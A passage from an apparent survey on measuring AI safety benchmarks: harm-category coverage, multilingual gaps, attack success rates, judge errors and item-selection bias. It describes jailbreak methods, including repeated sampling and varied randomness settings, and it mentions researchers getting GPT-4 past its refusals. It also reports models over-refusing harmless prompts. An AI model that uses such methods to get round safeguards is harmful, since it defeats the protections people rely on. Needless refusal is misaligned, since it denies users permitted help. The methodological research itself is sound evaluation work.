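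*A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) found large disagreements between the original labels of prompts for image generators and the labels they received under a common taxonomy. Most prompts originally labelled as discrimination or bias were relabelled as sexual content, although the common taxonomy has its own category for discrimination. Prompts in the rarer categories often belonged in several categories, so giving each prompt a single label is least reliable for the rare harms, which a study of coverage most needs to count correctly.

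How neglected a harm looks also depends on where the category boundaries are drawn. *SORRY-Bench* has a category for self-harm but puts the promotion of eating disorders under "harmful and unhealthy behaviors". One of the ten datasets it draws on has a single category for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. With that broader definition, the same prompts would make self-harm look less neglected.

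### Grouping prompts by meaning

With clustering, researchers don't have to agree on categories in advance. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) applied it to five open benchmarks: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company GretelAI. They mapped the prompts by meaning, much as Ganguli and colleagues had mapped the Anthropic attacks, then used a program to divide the flat map into clusters.

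The researchers used the silhouette score to judge how distinct the clusters were. For a single prompt it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where *a* is the prompt's average distance from others in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the prompt clearly belongs to its cluster, and a score near 0 means that it lies on a border. The average was 0.47, so a typical prompt was roughly half as far from its own cluster as from the next one. This is only moderate separation, and it may be flattering. Bennion and colleagues chose their settings partly to raise the score, and flattening the data can distort distances.

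They settled on six clusters, although one of their two methods for choosing the number suggested five. GPT-4 named the clusters based on four prompts from each. Its labels included hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. GretelAI's prompts were concentrated in privacy and WildGuardMix's in self-harm, a topic that was underrepresented in the ten datasets in the *SORRY-Bench* study.

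However, those two benchmarks also have by far the longest prompts, with medians above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. The clusters may therefore partly reflect length and style, as Bennion and colleagues acknowledge. Six clusters are also too few to show most rare harms. None of the labels included child abuse, for example, so any prompts about it must have been counted with something else. A harm missing from all five benchmarks could not have formed a cluster.

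*RACC* (2026) clusters a reference set of prompts by how the tested model represents them internally, then measures coverage as the share of those clusters that a new test set reaches. If there are 100 clusters and the new prompts fall into 40, coverage is 40%. A low score suggests that the prompts are repetitive. A high score is less informative, because a cluster with one prompt counts as much as a cluster with a thousand, and harms missing from the reference set don't lower the score.

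### Reviewing datasets by hand

Readers can learn from a dataset's documentation who wrote the prompts, in what language and for what purpose. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) records 23 such facts about each of 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) were only in English, 16 combined English with other languages, and ten were only in Chinese. Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Swedish had one dataset each.

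Very few datasets contained natural conversations between users and chat models. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers themselves. Another 26 came from templates, and language models generated 21 of the 102 datasets published since 2023. Röttger and colleagues worry that such data leaves out vulnerable people who are harmed without meaning to misuse the model. Someone in distress, for instance, is unlikely to write like a researcher trying to break a safeguard.

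The number of datasets also overstates the amount of new material. In 2024, 34 of the 59 new datasets took some or all of their prompts from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. Some practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had found labelling errors in the data they reused. One practitioner had selected prompts using OpenAI's moderation tool and then the safety classifier Llama Guard. This selection would leave out any harm that the tools fail to recognise, so nobody could count it in the new dataset.

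Developers used only a small part of the open safety datasets that existed. Röttger and colleagues looked at the release documents of 29 leading models in mid-2024 and found results on 14 of these datasets, six of which appeared only once.

Classifying whole datasets shows little about what proportion of their prompts covers each harm. Röttger and colleagues classed 53 datasets as covering "broad safety", but a dataset could qualify with hundreds of prompts about fraud and two about self-harm. They also expect to have missed some datasets. They started with 44 they knew of, received 51 suggestions after advertising their website on Twitter and Reddit, and found 49 more by following references. This search may have favoured work in English, so the true share of English-only datasets may be somewhat lower.

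Reviewers working by hand can, however, notice gaps that mapping or clustering existing prompts would not reveal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 benchmarks for agents and finds that most broad categories of risk now have some coverage. But none of the benchmarks checks whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises earlier work to save space, as every long-running agent eventually must.

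Reviewers don't always agree, though. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, gave 37 benchmarks a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine qualities, such as whether native speakers wrote the prompts. When the second author rescored 12 of them without seeing the first author's scores, the two gave the same score only 51% of the time. They rarely differed by more than one point, but one point is half the scale's range.

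### Gaps between languages

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that English still dominates benchmarks, training methods and studies of attacks, even though the review excluded studies that dealt only with English. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 publications that found the gap between English and other languages widening, with little attention even to major languages with plenty of digital text.

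Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, seven focused on low-resource languages, meaning languages with little digital text or few tests of their own. Nine of the ten benchmarks of general ability focused on such languages, so the difficulty of finding speakers or text can't fully explain the shortage in safety benchmarks. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks made no allowance for dialects or for people who mix languages.

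Translating English prompts adds languages with little effort, but the harms covered stay the same. One Indonesian benchmark in the review added seven country-specific categories that widely used taxonomies lack, including regional separatism. A set of translated prompts could cover every category in one of those taxonomies and still miss these harms.

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets containing Hausa, Swahili or French. For each language in a dataset, they recorded whether the material on each type of harm was native, meaning that people had originally written it in that language.

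| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Culturally adapted translation | Native |
| Misinformation | Translated or machine-written | Native | Translated |

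Neither African language had native data on self-harm or sexual content, which people often discuss in hints and euphemisms that a translation can miss. But a lack of resources doesn't explain the whole pattern. Swahili had native data on misinformation because researchers had collected Swahili posts about an election, while French had none.

Dataset totals can also be misleading. One Swahili dataset has 101,014 items, but it merges three older collections, and the same tweets appear in four of the datasets that Onuoha and colleagues audited. Only 300 prompts had been released from a Hausa dataset described as having 986. The audit covers only a sample of datasets, found by searching and following citations, so "none" in the table means none in these 20 datasets.

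### Putting a number on imbalance

When every item has a label, a single number can summarise how evenly a collection is spread across its categories. The table uses the hate-speech dataset of Vidgen and colleagues as an example, leaving out the 7,197 hateful entries from round one, which have no type label.

| Type of hate | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
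| Derogation | 3,574 | 3,206 | 3,127 | 9,907 | 65.8% |
| Animosity | 758 | 1,206 | 1,475 | 3,439 | 22.8% |
| Dehumanization | 261 | 315 | 330 | 906 | 6.0% |
| Threats | 376 | 148 | 82 | 606 | 4.0% |
| Support for hateful entities | 41 | 104 | 62 | 207 | 1.4% |
| All | 5,010 | 4,979 | 5,076 | 15,065 | 100% |

The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of category *i* and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero if every entry falls into one category. It is highest when all the categories are the same size, and with five categories that maximum is ln 5, or about 1.61. For the totals in the table,

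H = 0.276 + 0.337 + 0.169 + 0.129 + 0.059 ≈ 0.97

The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret than the entropy itself. A collection with three equally filled categories has an entropy of ln 3, and the exponential of that is 3. For this dataset, e^0.97 is about 2.6, so it is about as varied as a collection with 2.6 equally filled categories, although its taxonomy has five.

Having a taxonomy does not by itself balance a collection. The annotators labelled types of hate in three successive rounds, and the figure stayed almost the same, at 2.5, 2.7 and 2.6. They could have used the labels to see which types were scarce, but labelling alone did not add examples of those types.

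The single figure also doesn't show changes in individual categories. Threats fell from 376 entries in round two to 82 in round four while animosity nearly doubled, and these changes largely cancelled out in that figure. Anyone who wants to know whether a model recognises threats has to look at the category counts.

Insults may well be more common than threats on the forums that inspired the later rounds, and a dataset meant to resemble those forums should be uneven in the same way. But small categories are hard to measure. Vidgen and colleagues set aside a tenth of their data for testing, which would leave only about 21 test entries that support hateful people, events or organisations.

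### Estimating what nobody has tried yet

Entropy describes only the categories that already contain something. To estimate how much is missing, researchers can borrow a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good began developing at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next item will be of a new kind is

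U ≈ f₁ / n

where *n* is the number of items so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 30 kinds of attack appear once in a collection of 1,000, then U is 30/1,000, or 3%. About 30 of the next 1,000 attacks should be of kinds absent from the first 1,000, though several of them may share the same new kind.

If one of the 1,000 attacks were removed at random, the other 999 would still include its kind unless it was one of the 30 whose kind appears only once. The chance of that is 3%. The next attack somebody writes is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so the chance that it is of a new kind is also about 3%.

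Ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species they have yet to find. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) gives the example of the naturalist Corbet, who trapped 118 butterfly species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times. Good and Toulmin later showed that the expected number of new species in an equal period of further trapping is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on through the table, or 75. Software testers have adopted the approach. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the different ways a program behaves as "species", so the estimate indicates how likely further tests are to reveal something new.

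A collection can have large gaps even after new kinds become rare. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives a formula for the simple case where all kinds are equally common. With 500 kinds, each has a chance of (1 − 1/500)^1,000, or about 13.5%, of never appearing in 1,000 attacks, so about 68 would still be missing.

All of these estimates assume that new items come from the same source as the old ones, which for attacks means the same mix of writers, following the same instructions, against the same model. None of the Anthropic crowdworkers asked for harmful code, so nobody could have used counts of rare topics in their attacks to estimate how many such requests would arrive if the instructions mentioned code. Replacing a few of the busiest workers could also change the result.

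Writers who change their attacks in response to the model's replies cause a further problem. *STADS* (2018) examines a similar effect in programs that search for software bugs and adjust to what they find. These adjustments made the estimates considerably less accurate early in a search, but the error shrank as discoveries slowed. Retraining the target model between rounds would probably make the estimates less accurate again, since writers would have to look for new weaknesses.

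The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If 1,000 attacks have 20 broad tags and each tag appears at least twice, f₁ is zero and the estimate is that nothing is missing. Dividing the same attacks into several hundred narrow topics would probably leave many topics with only one attack, which would raise the estimate. Even if only 3% of future attacks will be of new kinds, those could include the most dangerous ones.

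## What scores on attack collections can and cannot show

The usual score on an attack collection is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a judge, human or automatic, counts as having produced a harmful reply. When a collection has several categories of harm, the rate equals

ASR = Σ w_c a_c

where a_c is the success rate within category *c* and w_c is that category's share of the attacks. The overall rate is therefore a weighted average, and the people who put the collection together set the weights, often without meaning to.

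Suppose a collection has 900 prompts about hate and 100 about self-harm, and two models have these success rates (lower is safer):

| | Hate (900 prompts) | Self-harm (100 prompts) | All 1,000 prompts | Equal weight for each category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 21% |
| Model B | 6% | 10% | 6.4% | 8% |

Model A looks slightly safer than model B overall, with six fewer successful attacks in 1,000 prompts, but it gives harmful replies to 40 of the 100 prompts about self-harm, compared with 10 for B. If each category counts equally, A looks much worse than B. A small change in the mix of prompts would also reverse the overall ranking, since B would have come out ahead if 118 of the 1,000 prompts had been about self-harm instead of 100. The overall gap could easily be due to chance, but the gap on self-harm almost certainly isn't.

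### Who should set the weights

The result of weighting categories equally depends on where the category boundaries are. If somebody split the hate prompts into nine categories of 100, one for each targeted group, equal weights would give the original 5.8% and 6.4% again.

Another option is to weight each category by how often real users send such requests. Suppose 2% of the harmful requests a product receives are about self-harm and the rest are about hate. Model A then fails on 2.8% of them and model B on 6.1%, so A looks better. But this treats every failure as equally serious. If a harmful reply about self-harm does ten times as much damage as one about hate, the weighted totals are 10.0 for A and 7.9 for B, so B looks better. B moves ahead once the damage is about 6.5 times as great, and counting prompts or users can't show whether it is.

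How serious a failure is depends on who uses the product and on a value judgement. A homework helper for teenagers and a tool for professional moderators need different weights for each category of failure. The people responsible for a product are best placed to choose those weights, preferably before they see the scores. Test makers can help by publishing the failure rate for each category so that others can apply their own weights.

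Few tests consider severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. As an illustration, Yu and colleagues combined failure rates with estimates of how common the requests are in real use, and found that systems with similar scores differed about tenfold in implied risk. They recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, because it describes a particular set of prompts.

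### When two success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, argue that published comparisons of attack success rates are often flawed in a similar way to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. A higher survival rate on the new drug would not show that it was better, however large the trial.

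Their condition for a meaningful comparison is that the two rates estimate the same kind of quantity and that each does so accurately. In practice, the attacks should pursue the same goals from the same or equivalent prompts, with the same number of tries. The testers should also use one definition of harm and a judge that applies it equally well in both tests. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a comparison that doesn't meet it may still reach the right conclusion, but the rates alone don't establish that conclusion.

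One of their cases concerns two ways of getting Llama 2 13B Chat, a model Meta released in 2023, to answer harmful requests. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for an older one. Their method varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. They collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and a program picked the worst-looking one for the judge. The older method got a single reply per request.

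If each reply to a request has an independent chance *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which method is better.

The average success rate for single tries doesn't determine the rate for many tries. Suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80. The attack success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If the model instead has a 20% chance of answering each request on each try, the rate for one try is still 20%, but almost every request succeeds at least once in 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they repeated the experiment. The rate for single replies stayed near 20%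 at all but the most random settings, while the share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 49 rose as the settings became more random.

They then tested how much an attacker gains by repeating the same request. They took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with sampling set to be very random. At least one reply was harmful for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The judges differed slightly, so the figures are not exactly comparable. But the original study's baseline allowed only one try per request and reached 31%, which made the jailbreaks look far more powerful than they were.

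A score based on a single try is closer to what happens when someone asks once and gives up, while a score based on many tries is closer to what a determined attacker can do, so it is a mistake to compare one with the other.

### Harmless prompts and uneven judges

A success rate also depends on whether the prompts are harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts in each of 16 categories, intending them to break the usage policies of large AI companies. In some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the unaltered requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were innocent. The adult-content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. On harmless prompts like these, a model that refuses gets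 a better safety score than one that answers them.

Errors by the judge can make equally safe models look different. If the true success rate is α, the rate that the judge reports is, on average,

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as harmful. In an example from the paper, attacks on two models truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet it reports 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This happens if it catches 76% of the harmful replies from the first model and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, while for the second model the figures are 90% and 30%.

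So a comparison of two models can mislead even when the same judge scores both with the same overall accuracy. Earlier researchers noticed that Claude 2.1 declined some requests in a way that two automatic judges often mistook for compliance, which rarely happened with other models. Human raters, who agreed only moderately about the Anthropic attacks, could also be stricter with one model's style than another's.

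Testers can correct for this if people check a sample of each model's replies. Rearranging the formula gives α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which is 50% for both models in the example. The sample must be large enough to estimate both error rates, and the people checking it must agree on what counts as harm.

### An audit of HELM Safety

Even with a reliable judge, a single score can combine several behaviours. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard that averages five safety tests. They asked whether four of the tests measure one underlying trait, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

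Three of the four prompt sets could no longer distinguish between the models. Across the leaderboard, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94% on the Anthropic collection, on a short test called SimpleSafetyTests, and on the harmful prompts in XSTest, which also tests whether models refuse harmless ones. A pass rate that high can hide a serious weakness. Model A in the example above would pass 94.2% of its prompts while failing 40% of those about self-harm.

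The fourth test, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%. It contains 400 requests, of which the audit used 398.

| Type of harm in HarmBench | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 25.1% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 16.8% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 16.3% |
| Illegal activities | 63 | 15.8% |
| Chemical or biological harm | 56 | 14.1% |
| Harassment | 25 | 6.3% |
| General harm | 22 | 5.5% |

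A model that improves by ten points on copyright gains 2.5 points overall, but the same improvement on harassment adds only 0.6. Small categories also provide weaker evidence that failures are rare. A model that passes all 25 harassment items could still fail up to about 11% of similar requests, at the 95% confidence level. If it passed all of 100 items, the limit would be about 3%.

Stewart and colleagues then fitted statistical models to the results of 81 AI models on HarmBench. The simplest kind gives each AI model one refusal score and each item a difficulty, and uses these to predict which AI models pass which items. If HarmBench measures a single trait, one score per AI model should predict results held back from the fitting about as well as several scores would. But three scores predicted them better, with one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests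 to reproduce copyrighted text. The best version with one score gave the actual result an average probability (geometric mean) of about 72%, compared with about 77% for the version with three. Seven scores, one for each type of harm, did only slightly better than three.

Models that did well on direct requests usually did well on requests with context (a correlation of 0.79), but their copyright scores were less closely correlated with either (0.45 and 0.60). This makes sense, because a model can recite a protected text only if it memorised the text in training, however it responds to harmful requests. The quarter of the HarmBench score that comes from copyright items therefore depends partly on memorisation. Without those items, separating direct requests from those with context still improved the predictions, but only a little.

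They also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. After matching models on their overall refusal score, they found 13 items that one company's models passed more often than the other's. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one such item remained. Many of the differences may therefore come from averaging unlike behaviours, though the finer matching could also have hidden real differences between the companies. The groups are small, and models from the same company resemble each other, so the 13 items are weak evidence about either company. The finding that a single score is not enough is better supported, because it held in every random split of the data.

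### Items chosen because a model failed them

Scores also depend on how test makers chose the items. Many keep an item because some model got it wrong, which makes the test harder but also biases it against that model.

Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and B fails 30 of the 100 questions that A fails. On a test of only those 100 questions, A scores 0% and B scores 70%, although they are equally good on the full set. A model related to A, such as one built from the same pretrained base, will share more of A's weak spots and might score 40%. Part of A's zero is also due to chance, since a copy of A retrained with a new random seed would get some of the questions right, as the question-answering experiments showed.

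A collection of prompts that worked on one chat model will make that model look worse than its rivals. Selection can also make a model look better. GPT-4 and Claude had both refused all 317 prompts that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made for *Jailbroken*, partly from Anthropic attacks, so those two models would look very safe on them.

A strong filter also narrows the range of scores, so a few examples can change how the models rank. Most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI. After they removed the examples that were easy for their strongest model, no model scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%.

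Using a panel of models to choose the items reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows why with a panel of four models that keeps a question if fewer than two of them answer it correctly. Model A's answer matters only when exactly one of the other three is right. The panel then drops the question if A is also right and keeps it if A is wrong. A's vote can therefore remove questions it answered correctly and keep ones it got wrong, but never the reverse, provided the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

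In real benchmarks, the effect on related models seems modest. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, Li found that filling half the panel with one line of models slightly lowered the scores of other models in that line. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, descendants of Llama 2 held half the panel's votes, and the unexpected changes in ranking were mostly among them and among models that scored close to chance.

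### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) used this kind of selection to build a test of expert knowledge. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions, and a program tried each one on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question passed if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review, and the final test has 2,500.

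When the test came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues wrote that these scores were low "partially by design". The scores were above zero because a model's answers vary from one try to the next, and Phan and colleagues cautioned against reading much into small differences near zero. But the questions were also hard for Grok 2, which had no part in the selection and scored only 3.0%.

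In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Most of the rise to that score must reflect real ability, because Grok 2 gained so little from not being used to select the questions. The early scores are less informative, since almost any model would have scored near zero on questions chosen because it had failed them.

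Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong answer keys, as it did with the crowdworkers' questions. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, nearly all of those 2,100 would have passed the check and made up about 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. Reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After later audits and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. Score differences between models near the top of the scale may partly depend on disputed answers, though not every disagreement is an error.

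### Rare failures in strong models

*Humanity's First Exam* applies selection by failure to easy questions. Researchers at Google kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed names, order or layout, and tested these on seven models. They dropped any group of related questions if fewer than three of four people could answer the original version. The final test has 136 groups of four questions.

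Because of this selection, a 3% error rate on the test doesn't mean a model gets 3% of everyday easy questions wrong. The bias against individual models should be smaller than in *Humanity's Last Exam*, since 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the questions were finished. However, the panel of seven included three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If related models share weaknesses, this may explain a little of OpenAI's lead.

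The table compares accuracy on a single try with the chance of getting all four tries right on each of the four questions in a group.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart on a single try but 29 points apart when every try has to be right. About four points of that gap come from Claude Opus 5.5 refusing harmless questions.

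GPT-6.2 Astra answers 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. If its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It does much better because its few errors recur on the same questions. It answers 97.5% of the questions correctly on all four of four tries, almost the same as its single-try accuracy. We therefore learn little about this model by repeating a question, and more by asking new ones. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it sometimes got wrong.

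Failure on one question also poorly predicted failure on the related ones. For the 12 best models, most groups with any error had errors on just one of the four questions, and it was often the same question for many models. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. It produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced 11.

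These questions are not attacks, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the error rates don't apply to harmful requests. But if refusals are similarly inconsistent, a safety test with one wording per request will miss many of a strong model's failures, and an attacker who rewords the request several times has a better chance of finding them.

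## Building attack sets from a list of harm categories

A test can miss a strong model's failures if it has only one wording for each request or only a few requests about a harm. In top-down collection, researchers address the shortage of requests by choosing the harm categories first and then writing attacks for each one. The Anthropic collection was bottom-up, meaning that people wrote the attacks first and reviewers later sorted a small sample of them.

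### From a list to a set of prompts

In top-down collection, researchers first choose sources for the taxonomy. They then define the categories, decide how many prompts each should have, write or generate the prompts, and check that each prompt fits its category.

For *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang and colleagues began with 2021 research that sorts the risks of language models into six areas. They dropped the area covering automation, access and environmental harm because they assumed the model handles only text and can't operate other software. They divided the other five areas into 12 types of harm and about 60 specific risks, and aimed for at least ten prompts per risk.

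GPT-4 wrote most of the questions, after the researchers found a way around its refusals. Some turned out to be harmless, such as "How can I scare someone?", which an adult playing with a child might ask. The researchers added a clearly risky context to such questions or dropped them, and ended up with 939 questions.

The 12 types range from 28 questions (adult content) to 136 (sensitive information about organisations and governments). By the entropy measure, the set is about as varied as one with 10.9 equally filled categories out of 12, compared with 2.6 out of five for the hate-speech dataset of Vidgen and colleagues. The quota evidently helped, but because it applies to each narrow risk, the broad types that the researchers divided most finely get more prompts. Wang and colleagues also kept only questions that a model should not simply answer. This makes the replies easier to judge,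 but they acknowledge that it may skew the mix, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Research, regulations or a language model as the source

| Collection | Source of the categories | Narrowest categories | Prompts | Prompts per narrowest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do-Not-Answer* | Research on risks | About 60 | 939 | About 15 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 8 government regulations and 16 company policies | 314 | 5,694 | About 18 |
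| HARM | Eight broad categories, mostly subdivided by GPT-4 | 2,255 | 128,766 | About 57 |

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) took its categories from government documents in the EU, the US and China and from the policies of nine AI companies. Its taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. Language models drafted prompts for each of the 314 most specific categories, and experts edited them, usually over two or three rounds, until every category had five to ten prompts. GPT-4o then wrote two more versions of each prompt, one in an uncommon dialect and one worded as if an authority had endorsed the request, and experts checked these too.

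Crowdworkers would be unlikely to think of some of the resulting categories. One covers automated decisions, such as asking a model to rule on a loan application. Zeng and colleagues compared their 45 mid-level categories with three earlier benchmarks. SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older datasets, covered 32 of the categories, and HarmBench covered 12. None of the three benchmarks covered automated decisions, non-consensual nudity or efforts to deter people from taking part in democracy.

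The comparison also found no coverage of discrimination against protected groups. This is surprising, because SALAD-Bench includes Anthropic attacks, and discrimination was one of the most common topics in those attacks. Zeng and colleagues may have counted those prompts under hate speech or "perpetuating harmful beliefs", which are separate categories in their taxonomy. An empty category doesn't always mean nobody has written the prompts.

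With so many categories, there is little evidence about each one. The 18 or so prompts in a typical category are about six requests, each worded three ways. If a model refused all six, and the wording made no difference, it could still comply with up to 39% of similar requests at the 95% confidence level. Refusing 18 unrelated requests would only lower that limit to 15%.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, divided harms much more finely. They chose eight broad categories, used an existing list of nearly 600 terms describing groups of people for bias, and had GPT-4 produce similar lists for the other seven. Their system, HARM, has 71 "axes", which are divided into "buckets" and then into "descriptors". For example, hopelessness is a descriptor in the emotional harm bucket of the self-harm axis.

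To generate questions, a program picks several descriptors, favouring those with few questions so far, and gives them to GPT-3.5 with some sample questions. GPT-3.5 writes new questions, which join the pool of samples. The first samples were Anthropic attacks that contained a descriptor. GPT-4 wrote samples for the descriptors that appeared in no attack. The program also varies the style of the questions, from direct requests to hints and moral dilemmas. It balances the number of questions per descriptor within each broad category, but not across categories. Bias has about 33 questions per descriptor and unethical behaviour has about 118.

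### The 148 self-harm prompts

BeaverTails, another attack dataset, has 14 harm categories and no subdivisions. To see what a finer taxonomy could reveal, Zhang and colleagues sorted its 148 self-harm prompts by HARM's descriptors, using keyword matching and manual review. Most of the prompts concerned a few behaviours, such as suicide. Emotional harm, which in HARM includes hopelessness, loneliness and persistent self-criticism, was nearly absent. HARM has about 10,000 self-harm prompts, which the program spread across the whole list of descriptors.

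A model could therefore do well on the BeaverTails self-harm prompts even though they do little to test how it replies to someone who feels worthless but never mentions suicide. But part of the gap comes from HARM's broad definition of self-harm, since many people would not count loneliness or chronic indecision. The list also contains near-duplicates, such as "self-loathing" and "extreme self-loathing", so it has fewer than 2,255 distinct harms.

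Zhang and colleagues also used their prompts for training. They took 3,808 questions that Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, had answered badly, paired its replies with safer ones from GPT-3.5, and added the pairs to about 62,000 existing training examples. The retrained model gave much safer replies to prompts from two other datasets, according to an automatic scorer. It also refused 16.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 2.8%. Zhang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same number of bottom-up attacks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using the taxonomy.

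### Sorting existing attacks afterwards

If existing collections contain suitable attacks, labeling them may take less work than writing new prompts. In *ALERT*, Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) labeled the Anthropic attacks, keeping only the first message from each conversation. Many of these messages were harmless, such as a request for a new workout routine.

A program then sorted the messages into 32 categories, mainly by keyword. When a message matched several categories, a classifier chose one, and a language model judged whether messages without keywords were relevant. About 10,000 of the 38,961 attacks remained. Some categories still had few prompts, so the researchers set a minimum of 100 per category and made up the shortfall with templates that a language model paraphrased. This brought the total to about 15,000, so roughly a third of the prompts did not come from the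 Anthropic attackers. The dataset also includes another 30,000 prompts, which are versions of these altered to get past safeguards.

*ALERT* has much clearer coverage than the original collection, but it leaves out how attackers followed up a refusal or built towards a request. This omission matters because in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, each further message raised the odds of an unsafe reply. *ALERT*'s labels were right for 94 of 100 sampled prompts, but that sample has only about three prompts per category, too few to show whether the labels for rare harms are reliable.

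*RedBench* (2026) combines 37 datasets into a set of 29,362 samples and sorts them by 22 risk categories and 19 domains, or subject areas. It includes both attack prompts and prompts that test refusal.

With shared labels, researchers can compare datasets, see which categories are nearly empty, and report a failure rate for each harm instead of one average. But labeling a dataset doesn't add attacks that nobody wrote, such as requests for harmful code, which the Anthropic collection lacks. Tests that share categories can still measure safety differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found that benchmarks for agents rank models differently partly because of how they measure safety, and that 24 of the 40 it covers don't measure whether the agent is still useful.

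Relabelling can also preserve old mistakes. *DANGERLENS* (2026) mapped the categories of several older test suites to eight broad ones and gave each prompt the new label for its old category, without rechecking the prompt itself. This is quick, but prompts that were mislabelled in the source stay mislabelled. Onuoha and colleagues found at least ten incompatible labelling schemes in the 20 datasets they audited. They called their own mapping "a documented judgment, not a measurement" and kept the original labels so that others could redo it.

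### Harms that are not on the list

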